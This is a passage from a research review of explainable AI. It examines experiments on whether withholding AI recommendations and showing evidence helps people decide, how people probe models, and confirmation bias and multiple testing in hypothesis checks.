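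The improvement in the Brier score is statistically significant (p = 0.016 against recommendations and 0.003 against explanations only) but small, about a third of the typical difference between two participants in the same group. All three groups also scored worse than someone who knew nothing and gave each price about a third of the points, which would score 0.22 on average. People were often confident and wrong. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the hypothesis-driven display helped people or only harmed them less.

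To find out how people used the evidence, Le and colleagues repeated the task with 95 new participants and asked them to explain each answer. They kept this experiment separate because having to give reasons makes people think harder, which could have changed the scores. They analysed 1,031 explanations and noted whether each drew on the model's evidence or only on the features of the house and the participant's own knowledge. On 10 of the 12 houses, the hypothesis-driven group used the evidence more than the other groups did. The explanation-only group often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

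The explanations also show that people noticed uncertainty. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, and a participant wrote that "both medium or low could be viable". Someone who saw only a recommendation of "low" would have had no sign that "medium" was nearly as well supported.

### When the model is wrong half the time

Le and colleagues selected the 12 houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about the other six. This makes it easy to measure both kinds of error, but few organisations would use a model that is wrong half the time, and the model's error rate affects which display performs best.

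We can make a rough calculation from the table. When the model was right, 82% of the recommendation group's answers were right, compared with 76% of the hypothesis-driven group's. When the model was wrong, at most 26% of the recommendation group's answers were right, compared with at most 47% of the hypothesis-driven group's. These are upper limits because someone who avoids one wrong price may still choose the other wrong one. If the model made 50 wrong predictions in every 100, the recommendation group would get at most 54 answers right and the hypothesis-driven group at most 61. If it made only 10, the limits would be 77 and 73, and the recommendation group would do better.

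People would decide equally accurately with either display if the model were wrong about 24% of the time. That error rate would be somewhat higher if some people who reject a wrong prediction also miss the right answer. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate model the same way, which may not be true if they have time to learn how accurate it is.

Participants also had no means of avoiding the mistake that the term "over-reliance" implies. They did not know how often the model was wrong. Since the evidence nearly always adds up to the model's own answer, a participant who weighed it perfectly would have been wrong about half the houses. To do better, people had to use their own knowledge of houses to judge when to go against the evidence. The evidence could help by showing where the model was unsure, but not when the model was confident and wrong, as it was about the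 expensive house that everyone judged to be medium-priced.

Alshehri and colleagues also used software that was right half the time. They asked 275 people to watch for illegal fishing in six scenarios, each showing a ship's path on a map. Participants estimated which of three ports the ship was heading for and judged whether to send the coast guard. One group saw the software's prediction and another saw the probability of each possibility, both with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group saw the strongest evidence for and against each possibility, but no prediction.

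With six scenarios and two decisions, there are 12 comparisons with each of the other displays:

| Hypothesis-driven display compared with | Significantly better | Significantly worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Probabilities with explanation | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Alshehri and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that their method improves decisions in complex scenarios. Four of the six scenarios were designed to be complex. In those four, the hypothesis-driven display did better than the plain prediction in three comparisons, worse in three, and about the same in two.

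For the choice of port, the plain prediction gave the best scores in scenarios 1 to 3 and the worst in scenarios 4 to 6. The hypothesis-driven display did the reverse, and the display with probabilities fell in between in all six. Alshehri and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the scenarios, although they had designed scenario 3 to be hard. The same pattern would appear if the software had been right about the port in the first three scenarios and wrong in the last three, because a plain answer helps most when it is correct. Complexity may still be part of the cause if the software tends to fail in complex situations.

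The reliance figures fit this reading. For the choice of port, the hypothesis-driven group relied less on wrong predictions than both other groups, but it also made more errors when the software was right (under-reliance). For the coast guard decision, the differences in under-reliance were in the opposite direction but too uncertain to count as a finding. Participants also found the plain prediction's explanations more satisfying and the hypothesis-driven tool less predictable.

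A larger experiment looked at online moderation, where EU law requires platforms to let users report illegal content and requires those reports to give reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) showed 450 people a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, for example through hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to choose the legal provision that a post violated and explain their choice. Some worked alone, some had an assistant that highlighted one provision with a short rationale, and some had an evaluative assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions.

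Each participant with an assistant received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error: a provision close to the right one (such as incitement instead of hate speech), one that was related but too broad, and one that was irrelevant. When the AI was wrong, users of the evaluative assistant chose the right provision more often than users of the conventional one, and their mistakes were legally closer to the correct answer. The advantage was greatest for the near misses and the overly broad provisions, which are probably the hardest errors for a layperson to spot unaided.

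People decided faster with the conventional assistant when its suggestion was correct, but the reasons they gave were no better than those of people who worked alone, and sometimes worse. The law requires reasons as well as a category, so accuracy scores alone would not show this problem.

### Evidence that people have to ask for

Kornowicz found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. The recommendations came from a simple statistical model and the evidence from SHAP values. Kornowicz added a written description of the evidence after people struggled with bar charts in a pretest.

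| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind buttons) | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The evaluative AI group did worst on average and the recommendation-only group did best, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), which does not show that the groups were equal. The 95% interval for evaluative AI compared with no AI, calculated from the published averages and their spread, runs from about 0.01 better to 0.07 worse. This makes a substantial benefit unlikely and is weak evidence of harm.

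The evidence-only and evaluative AI groups had access to the same information, but the evaluative AI group had to click to see it. Most of that group did so in every round, usually opening both sides within a few seconds, while the rest opened it less often or not at all. Miller wanted people to choose which evidence to explore and when. This choice also lets them skip the evidence, and Kornowicz's design gave them no recommendation to use instead.

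After the task, participants described how they had decided. In the group without AI, 92% mentioned at least one characteristic of the person, compared with 55% in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI even when it gave no recommendation. That is possible, but people with an AI could also write about the AI, as half of the evaluative AI group did, and a short free-text answer is a weak measure of how much someone thought.

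People seem more willing to look at evidence when they can read and judge it for themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI that labelled claims as true or false. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. They named the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right, was certain or explained its verdict. An explanation made them use the documents less, unless it seemed incomplete or flawed.

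In pilot sessions, the researchers at first asked people to decide whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI. To make people pay attention to it, the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

Every participant in the main experiment saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment does not test the effect of withholding a recommendation. It does show that "evidence" can mean very different things. Readers can use a document to check the AI, and the document may contradict it. A SHAP value or weight of evidence comes from the model itself, and most people cannot check it, so they may find it less useful. Ease of access also matters. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28%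 of the time.

### How much evidence people require

Two equally accurate people can make different mistakes, for example if one accuses too many innocent suspects and the other lets too many guilty ones go. Benk and Miller looked for such differences among 290 people in the UK who were solving word puzzles. Each puzzle had 16 words, some misleading, and participants had to say whether a given theme was present. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time.

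Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates two properties of a decision maker. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell puzzles that contain the theme from puzzles that don't. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Let H be the share of present themes the person finds and F the share of absent themes the person wrongly reports. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Then

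d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose someone judges 100 puzzles with the theme and 100 without, and says yes to 70 with it and 10 without. Then d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and the criterion c is 0.38. If the person lowers the criterion by 0.34 while d′ stays the same, they will say yes to 81 puzzles with the theme and 17 without. Correct answers rise only from 160 to 164, but false alarms, which for a forensic analyst would be innocent people matched to a crime, rise by 70%.

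The experiment had five groups. The table shows how far each kind of help shifted the criterion compared with having no AI:

| Help from the AI | Shift in criterion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation, with other interpretations to explore | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

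Neither accuracy, measured by the Brier score, nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But recommendations made people more willing to say yes. The groups that saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion for saying yes further between the ten training puzzles and the ten test puzzles, while the hypothesis-driven group did not.

The people in the third row had both a recommendation and the means to explore alternatives, which helps to fill the gap left by the house-price experiment. Their criterion fell about as much as it did with a recommendation alone. Adding alternatives to a recommendation therefore does not seem to be enough to keep people's standard of evidence unchanged.

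The evidence for the hypothesis-driven design is less certain than the p-values suggest. Its shift of −0.09 is not clearly different from zero, but it is also not clearly different from the −0.19 shift for recommendations. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. The difference of 0.25 between the hypothesis-driven design and explained recommendations is much more convincing.

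Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which assumes that the original criterion was better. Their statistical model puts that criterion at 1.16, which is very cautious. A person with that criterion and a d′ of 1.8 would find only 40 of 100 themes and raise 2 false alarms. Lowering the criterion to 0.82 would bring this to 53 themes and 4 false alarms. If both mistakes are equally bad, that is an improvement. The change is worrying only where a false alarm is much worse than a miss, as it is for the forensic analyst. A hospital screening for a treatable disease might welcome it.

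The hypothesis-driven group also took longer to apply the unchanged standard, spending 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who had only a recommendation. Evidence also slowed people down in Kornowicz's experiment, by about 10 to 16 seconds per decision, but not in the house-price task. In the ship task, people who saw probabilities took about 15% longer than the hypothesis-driven group. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis-driven group may have used the evidence to confirm what they already thought instead of going through every option. That would explain why they were faster, but it is the opposite of what Miller hoped for.

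### Why the results conflict

The five experiments that withheld the recommendation differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Cases where the AI was wrong | Possible answers | Evaluative AI compared with recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (Le and colleagues) | 50% | 3 | Better |
| Illegal posts (Sekwenz and colleagues) | 50% | Several | Better when the AI was wrong |
| Ships (Alshehri and colleagues) | 50% | 3 ports; yes or no | Mixed |
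| Word puzzles (Benk and Miller) | 30% | 2 | Same accuracy |
| Incomes (Kornowicz) | 25% | 2 | No significant difference |

The benefits appear where the AI was wrong half the time and disappear where it was wrong in 25–30% of cases, close to the break-even point estimated from the house prices. One explanation is that recommendations help less when they are often wrong, so hiding them does less harm. This requires no assumptions about how people think, but five experiments are too few to establish a rule.

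The number of possible answers could matter just as much. If there are only two, all the evidence for one is evidence against the other. Kornowicz's task asked whether someone earned more or less than the median, so the evidence for and against was the same information as an ordinary SHAP explanation. With three house prices, a person who sees only the evidence for "medium" learns little about how "low" compares with "high", so evidence about the other prices gives them new information. Miller's skin-lesion example had seven diagnoses. Because the experiments with more answers also had more AI errors, we can't tell from their results which of the two made the difference.

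Payment also differed. Le and colleagues paid £4, with a £2 bonus for getting at least nine of the 12 houses right. Participants could not improve their chance of the bonus by admitting they were unsure, although the Brier score measures honest uncertainty as well as correct answers. Kornowicz paid £3 and up to £6 more, depending on the participant's Brier score. The higher stakes came closer to the kind of decision Miller had in mind, but some participants still didn't open the evidence.

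Kornowicz points out that the interface in the house-price study first showed the evidence for a low price, which could also have steered participants towards that answer.

### How much could the evidence have helped?

When an experiment finds no benefit from an explanation, the explanation may have been bad, or the task may have left little to gain. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to check for the second problem before recruiting participants. The researcher defines the decision, the available information and the scoring rule, then calculates the expected score of an ideal decision maker who knows how the information relates to the outcome. The researcher compares this with the score of the best fixed answer, which ignores the information. The difference is the most anyone could gain from it.

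A SHAP chart doesn't help this ideal decision maker, because the software computes it from the features and the model, so it contains no information about the case that the features don't already contain. It can only help people who overlook or misuse some of that information. Jessica Hullman writes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that an explanation may help a person by "unlocking" information in the features, but the benefit can't exceed what the ideal decision maker gets from those features.

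Kornowicz's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Always answering 50%, the best fixed answer, scores 0.25. The statistical model scored 0.178 on the people in the experiment, and more complex models did not do significantly better, so 0.178 is a reasonable stand-in for the ideal. Using the details of each person could therefore improve the score by about 0.072. Participants without any AI scored 0.200, so they had already gained 0.050 of this. The evidence could have improved their score by at most another 0.022 or so.

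Individual scores varied by about 0.1 within each group of 60 to 90 people, so chance alone shifts the difference between two averages by nearly 0.02. The experiment could easily have missed even the largest available benefit. The estimate of that benefit is uncertain because the experiment used only 20 individuals, and on a larger test sample the model scored 0.155, which would leave twice as much room for improvement. Even so, the lack of improvement is better evidence about this task than about evaluative AI in general. The limited room for improvement doesn't explain why the evaluative AI group had the worst average.

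Guo and colleagues also recommend first asking people for their own judgements and calculating how much the details of each case could improve them. If people already use nearly all of those details, presenting the evidence differently will not help them much. The researchers would run an experiment only after both steps, and would then compare the benefit they observed with the benefit that was possible.

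Hullman argued earlier, in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), that many experiments ranking interfaces or explanations are uninformative because they define the decision too loosely. In the house-price task, for example, a perfectly rational participant would need to know how often the model was wrong to decide how far to trust it. Participants who assumed it was usually right would have been sensible to follow it, but the experiment would have counted this as over-reliance.

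### Do experts respond differently?

Miller proposed evaluative AI for experts, but nearly all these participants were members of the public working through online platforms. Benk and Miller report that expertise did not protect people from the shift in their criterion, meaning that participants who knew more about such puzzles solved them better but were no more resistant to recommendations. Even these participants were in quite a different position from a forensic analyst with 20 years of experience and a professional reputation to lose.

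Research on diagnosis suggests that medical expertise changes how people respond to AI. Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) describe two experiments on skin disease, with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, in which AI assistance improved accuracy overall. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the laypeople tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while the clinicians were more likely to notice its mistakes. These experiments did not test evaluative AI. But if clinicians over-rely less to begin with, hiding the recommendation has less over-reliance to reduce, and the increase in under-reliance may matter more. Le and colleagues cite supporting studies in which radiologists who made their own judgement first tended to use the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

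The only evidence from experts using such a tool in their own work comes from a hospital in Norway. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* describes the 18 months researchers spent with a team whose software estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used it with nine infants. For ethical reasons, the clinicians could see the estimate only after they had decided on treatment.

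At first, the software gave only a single number for an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, estimated from a video. When it put one infant's risk at 1%, a clinician who was slightly worried about the child asked to see what in the video had led to that estimate. The team had expected requests for technical explanations, but after watching the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a short clip together, they added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second window. The clinicians could then go straight to the moments with high estimated risk and judge the movements themselves. In one case they found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own.

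Like evaluative AI, the tool let clinicians check their own hypothesis against evidence they could see and were trained to interpret. But it also gave an answer, which influenced them. For the eighth infant, the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low, but the software estimated it at 76%. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

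A second opinion should prompt clinicians to look again, and the software did so because its output openly conflicted with their judgment. A list of evidence without a number might not have had that effect. It is unclear whether the extra attention was justified, since clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old. With nine infants and no comparison group, the study also could not show whether the tool led to better decisions.

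## How well do people test their own hypotheses about a model?

People who can edit a model's inputs and watch the output change tend to learn somewhat more about the model than people who look at fixed examples, but this has not reliably helped them decide when to follow it. The experiments mostly let participants explore freely without first stating a hypothesis, so they cover how people probe a model but not the full process of stating a hypothesis, testing it and revising it.

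### What people learn by probing

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm chose graduate students. The algorithm was a linear model, which multiplies each of an applicant's attributes by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some participants could edit an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while others could only browse fixed profiles. Half of each group also saw a chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

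Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Most people would guess that better grades help, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. These averages follow from their regression coefficients:

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
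| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Editing led to about 1.6 more correct answers than the fixed interfaces and took 4.3 minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes, but their coefficients imply that they counted the control group among the fixed interfaces. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, although the model was unusually easy to probe. It was linear, so each attribute had the same weight for everyone, and people could learn a lot about other applicants by testing one. In a random forest, a smaller loan might help one applicant and make no difference to another.

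People don't always learn more from probing than from reading. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations about AI with static material and found that people in every group learned, with no significant difference between the groups.

People are poor judges of how much they have learned. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, editing raised people's ratings of their own understanding, while the chart improved quiz scores but not these ratings. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants who changed the concepts a model relied on rated their understanding lower on several questions, perhaps because confused people were more likely to make changes.

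### Better understanding, same decisions

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) had people predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release or reoffend in two tasks, and guess someone's profession from a short biography in a third. Each task had 1,296 participants. Interactive explanations let them change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how this affected the model's prediction. Static explanations only highlighted important features.

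The interactive version did not make people more accurate or less likely to follow wrong predictions, although they found it more useful in the two criminal-justice tasks. This is compatible with the admissions result, because someone who understands a model well enough to predict its every output still needs other knowledge to spot its mistakes. Mistakes were common in the release task, where the model was right about 68% of the time for defendants like those in its training data and 55% for younger ones.

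Liu and colleagues also warn that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases. When asked which features had most influenced their own predictions, people who had used the interactive version named age and offence type more often in one task, and race and sex more often in the other. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. This part of the study was exploratory, and it ranked features by their correlation with what defendants actually did, not by their weight in the model. By that measure, race was among the top three features in the second task. Someone who finds by probing that a model responds to race has learned something true about the model, and the harm comes from copying that response in their own predictions.

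In a pilot with 15 people, some barely touched the controls and others played with them too much. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues responded by adding a video example and a counter that reminded people to use the controls. Asking people to write down a claim first might have helped more, since they would then know what to change.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use five explanation methods, including SHAP and a what-if tool, through a dashboard or one of three chat assistants. The first assistant followed a script. The second, an "evaluative" version, steered people towards the three features they had said mattered most,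 which comes closest to having them test their own ideas. The third ran on GPT-4 and accepted free-form questions.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the GPT-4 group did so most often. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. They also found that people who reported more understanding over-relied more on the model, which supports this explanation. The second row of the table is based on at most three applicants per person,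 so its percentages are rough.

A fluent assistant can still make testing easier. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to handle the conversation in TalkToModel, the system that answers typed questions about a model, and leaves the rest unchanged. In a study with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. But on 71 test questions, between 6% and 9% of the assistant's replies did not faithfully report what the explanation software had returned. Users can't detect a misreported score from the reply alone, so the assistant should show the original number beside its summary.

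### Testing a crowd's guesses

Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, collect guesses from many people about what an image model attends to, and then test them:

1. Software marks the patches of each image that most affect the model's output.
2. Crowd workers say what the patches show, such as an object, its parts, its colour or its shape. A marked patch could matter because it is a spoon or because it is yellow, and the software can't tell which.
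3. The software links these concepts in a causal diagram. One version uses a template, in which an object brings its colour and shape into the picture and all three can affect the output. Another infers the arrows from the data.
4. A regression estimates each concept's effect on the output. For a colour, it adjusts for the object that has the colour.
5. The fitted equations answer what-if questions, such as whether the model would still see a kitchen if there were no chair.

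To check the method, Biswas and colleagues planted biases in two models through their training photographs. For example, teaspoons mostly lay on yellow backgrounds, cutlery on black and fish slices on green. Fifty-eight workers then supplied most of the 565 annotations, which covered 275 images from this collection and a second one.

For one of the models, yellow and black appeared among the five strongest concepts for teaspoons and cutlery. Green did not appear among the five strongest for fish slices, and it ranked slightly above yellow for teaspoons. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the method can uncover planted biases, and that it uncovers colours more easily than shapes, but it would be fairer to say that it can uncover some planted biases.

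The paper also reports a test on newly collected images that contained the supposed causes of each class. The model ranked the expected class first in 34–41% of cases and in its top two in 68–74%. Ranking the three classes at random would give 33% and 67%, so the explanations predicted very little about new images, although the paper describes the top-two result as a significant jump.

CHIME is still a useful design because it separates proposing a hypothesis from testing it. Its test could be stronger, since the regression compares existing images. Removing the chair from a picture and running the model again would test the claim directly. The workers also never saw how their guesses did in the test, so they couldn't revise them.

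### Looking only where the guess fits

People often test a guess on cases where they expect it to hold. The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to work it out. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. Both fit, but the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-2-3, would expose the mistake.

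Six people got the rule right on their first announcement. For every triple that fitted their current guess, they had tried 1.79 that didn't. The ratio for everyone else was 0.24.

The same thing can happen to Maya, the regulator investigating the bank. Suppose she suspects that the model marks down applicants over 60, when it actually marks down everyone over 40. Every 65-year-old she tests will seem to confirm her suspicion. She has to test someone younger, such as a 50-year-old, to discover that the model also marks down people under 60.

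Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit a guess is not necessarily a bias. It works well when the guess is too broad. Suppose Maya guesses that the model marks down everyone over 60, but it marks down only those who ask for long loans. If she tests applicants over 60, she will soon meet a 65-year-old with a short loan and an unaffected score. She doesn't know in advance whether her guess is too broad or too narrow, so she needs to test both applicants who fit it and applicants who don't. Choosing cases because they make the model look good is harder to defend. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a data scientist who believes that large transactions signal fraud, and evaluates a model on large frauds it caught while ignoring the small, sophisticated ones it missed.

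The obvious remedy is to prompt people to look for cases that would prove them wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two such prompts, both adapted from research on people, on language models playing Wason's game. One asks the player to reverse some property of the previous triple. The other asks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The table averages their results:

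| Share of games in which the model found the rule | No prompt | Reverse a property | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Their headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches only the first row. The hidden rules were also fairly broad, which favours tests that try to disprove the guess. This is good evidence for adding such a prompt to a reasoning model that investigates another model. It is only indirect evidence for a person testing a credit model, but trying one applicant who should not be affected takes very little effort.

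### Testing many claims

Someone who tests enough false claims will eventually confirm one by chance. At the 5% significance level, a test of a false claim gives a false positive 5% of the time. If 20 claims are all false and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on the same applicants are usually related, which changes the 64%, but the average is still one false positive per 20 tests.

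This problem affects claims that generalise from a sample, such as Maya's claims about groups of applicants. It doesn't affect Jack when he edits his own application and reruns a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Even if he tries 20 changes, each result is a fact about how the model treats his application.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive under 5%. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. A test that would normally detect an effect 80% of the time detects it about 41% of the time with the correction.

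The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the rest are large, Bonferroni accepts one claim and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three. With independent tests, on average no more than 5% of the claims it accepts will be false. The procedure suits a user who is screening many ideas and will check the accepted claims on new applicants.

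Both corrections require a complete count of the tests, including those the user gave up on, which is another reason to record hypotheses before testing them, as the automated agent HYVE does. There is little direct evidence that recording helps ordinary users of explanation tools, but the loan experiment by He and colleagues shows how it helps readers. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They write in their abstract that a conversational interface can improve understanding compared with a dashboard, but their test of that hypothesis found no significant difference. They also disclose that they added the GPT-4 group later, so readers know to treat its results as exploratory.

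### Taking the model for the world

A user may run a sound test and still draw the wrong conclusion, by treating an effect on the model's output as an effect in real life. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, studied this by asking participants about an imaginary friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system predicts that he earns less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend that he buy a plant to earn more, and did the same for eight other factors, including a master's degree and expensive haircuts.

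In the first experiment, with 93 participants, people who read the explanations gave significantly stronger recommendations than those who saw only the prediction. The explanations did not significantly change how strongly people expected plant owners to earn more, so they seem to have changed beliefs about causes, not just about which things go together. Recommendations for a degree or a change of sector did not rise significantly, probably because people already believed these raise pay.

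The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a correction. Half the participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors do not necessarily cause higher salaries. Among those who saw the explanations, the note lowered the recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. This is direct evidence that a simple note can help, but the participants read fixed explanations once. Someone who has run the test personally might be more careful or more convinced.

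A tool for testing hypotheses would need different wording. When Jack halves the loan amount and the score rises, the change caused the rise, so calling it a correlation would be wrong. A better note would be "This shows how the model's score changes, not whether you would be more likely to repay." The tool should show this note beside every result, because the confusion arises when people read the score.

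### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Careful testing can't reveal an influence that nobody suspects. Arcuschin and colleagues discovered a hiring model's preference for Spanish-speaking applicants because software proposed the hypothesis. A fixed overview, such as a SHAP summary of every feature, can also give users hypotheses to test.

The chart in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was an overview of this kind. People who saw it gave about 0.8 more correct answers if their profiles were fixed and 0.6 more if they could edit them. These gains were less than half the gain from editing and close to the smallest the experiment could detect, but the group with both the chart and editing did best. The chart also described the linear model completely, which an overview of a more complex model usually can't do.

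Fixed explanations of single cases can also help people predict a model's decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, trained 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit. Those who read counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who read none, but no better than those who read causal explanations ("John was over the limit because he drank 5 units"). The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the explanations more.

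*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals giving a range of values significantly improved people's understanding of a model, while those giving a single value did not. Jack's test of half the loan amount also gives a single value. A tool could test amounts between half and the full loan and show him where, if anywhere, the decision changes.

An overview may also narrow what people ask, much as the marked patches limited what CHIME's workers could suggest. It would be sensible for users to write down their own claims first, then look at the overview and add to the list. Maya would start with her questions about age and gender, and might then learn from the overview that the model also gives weight to whether an applicant has a telephone, a feature in the German Credit data.
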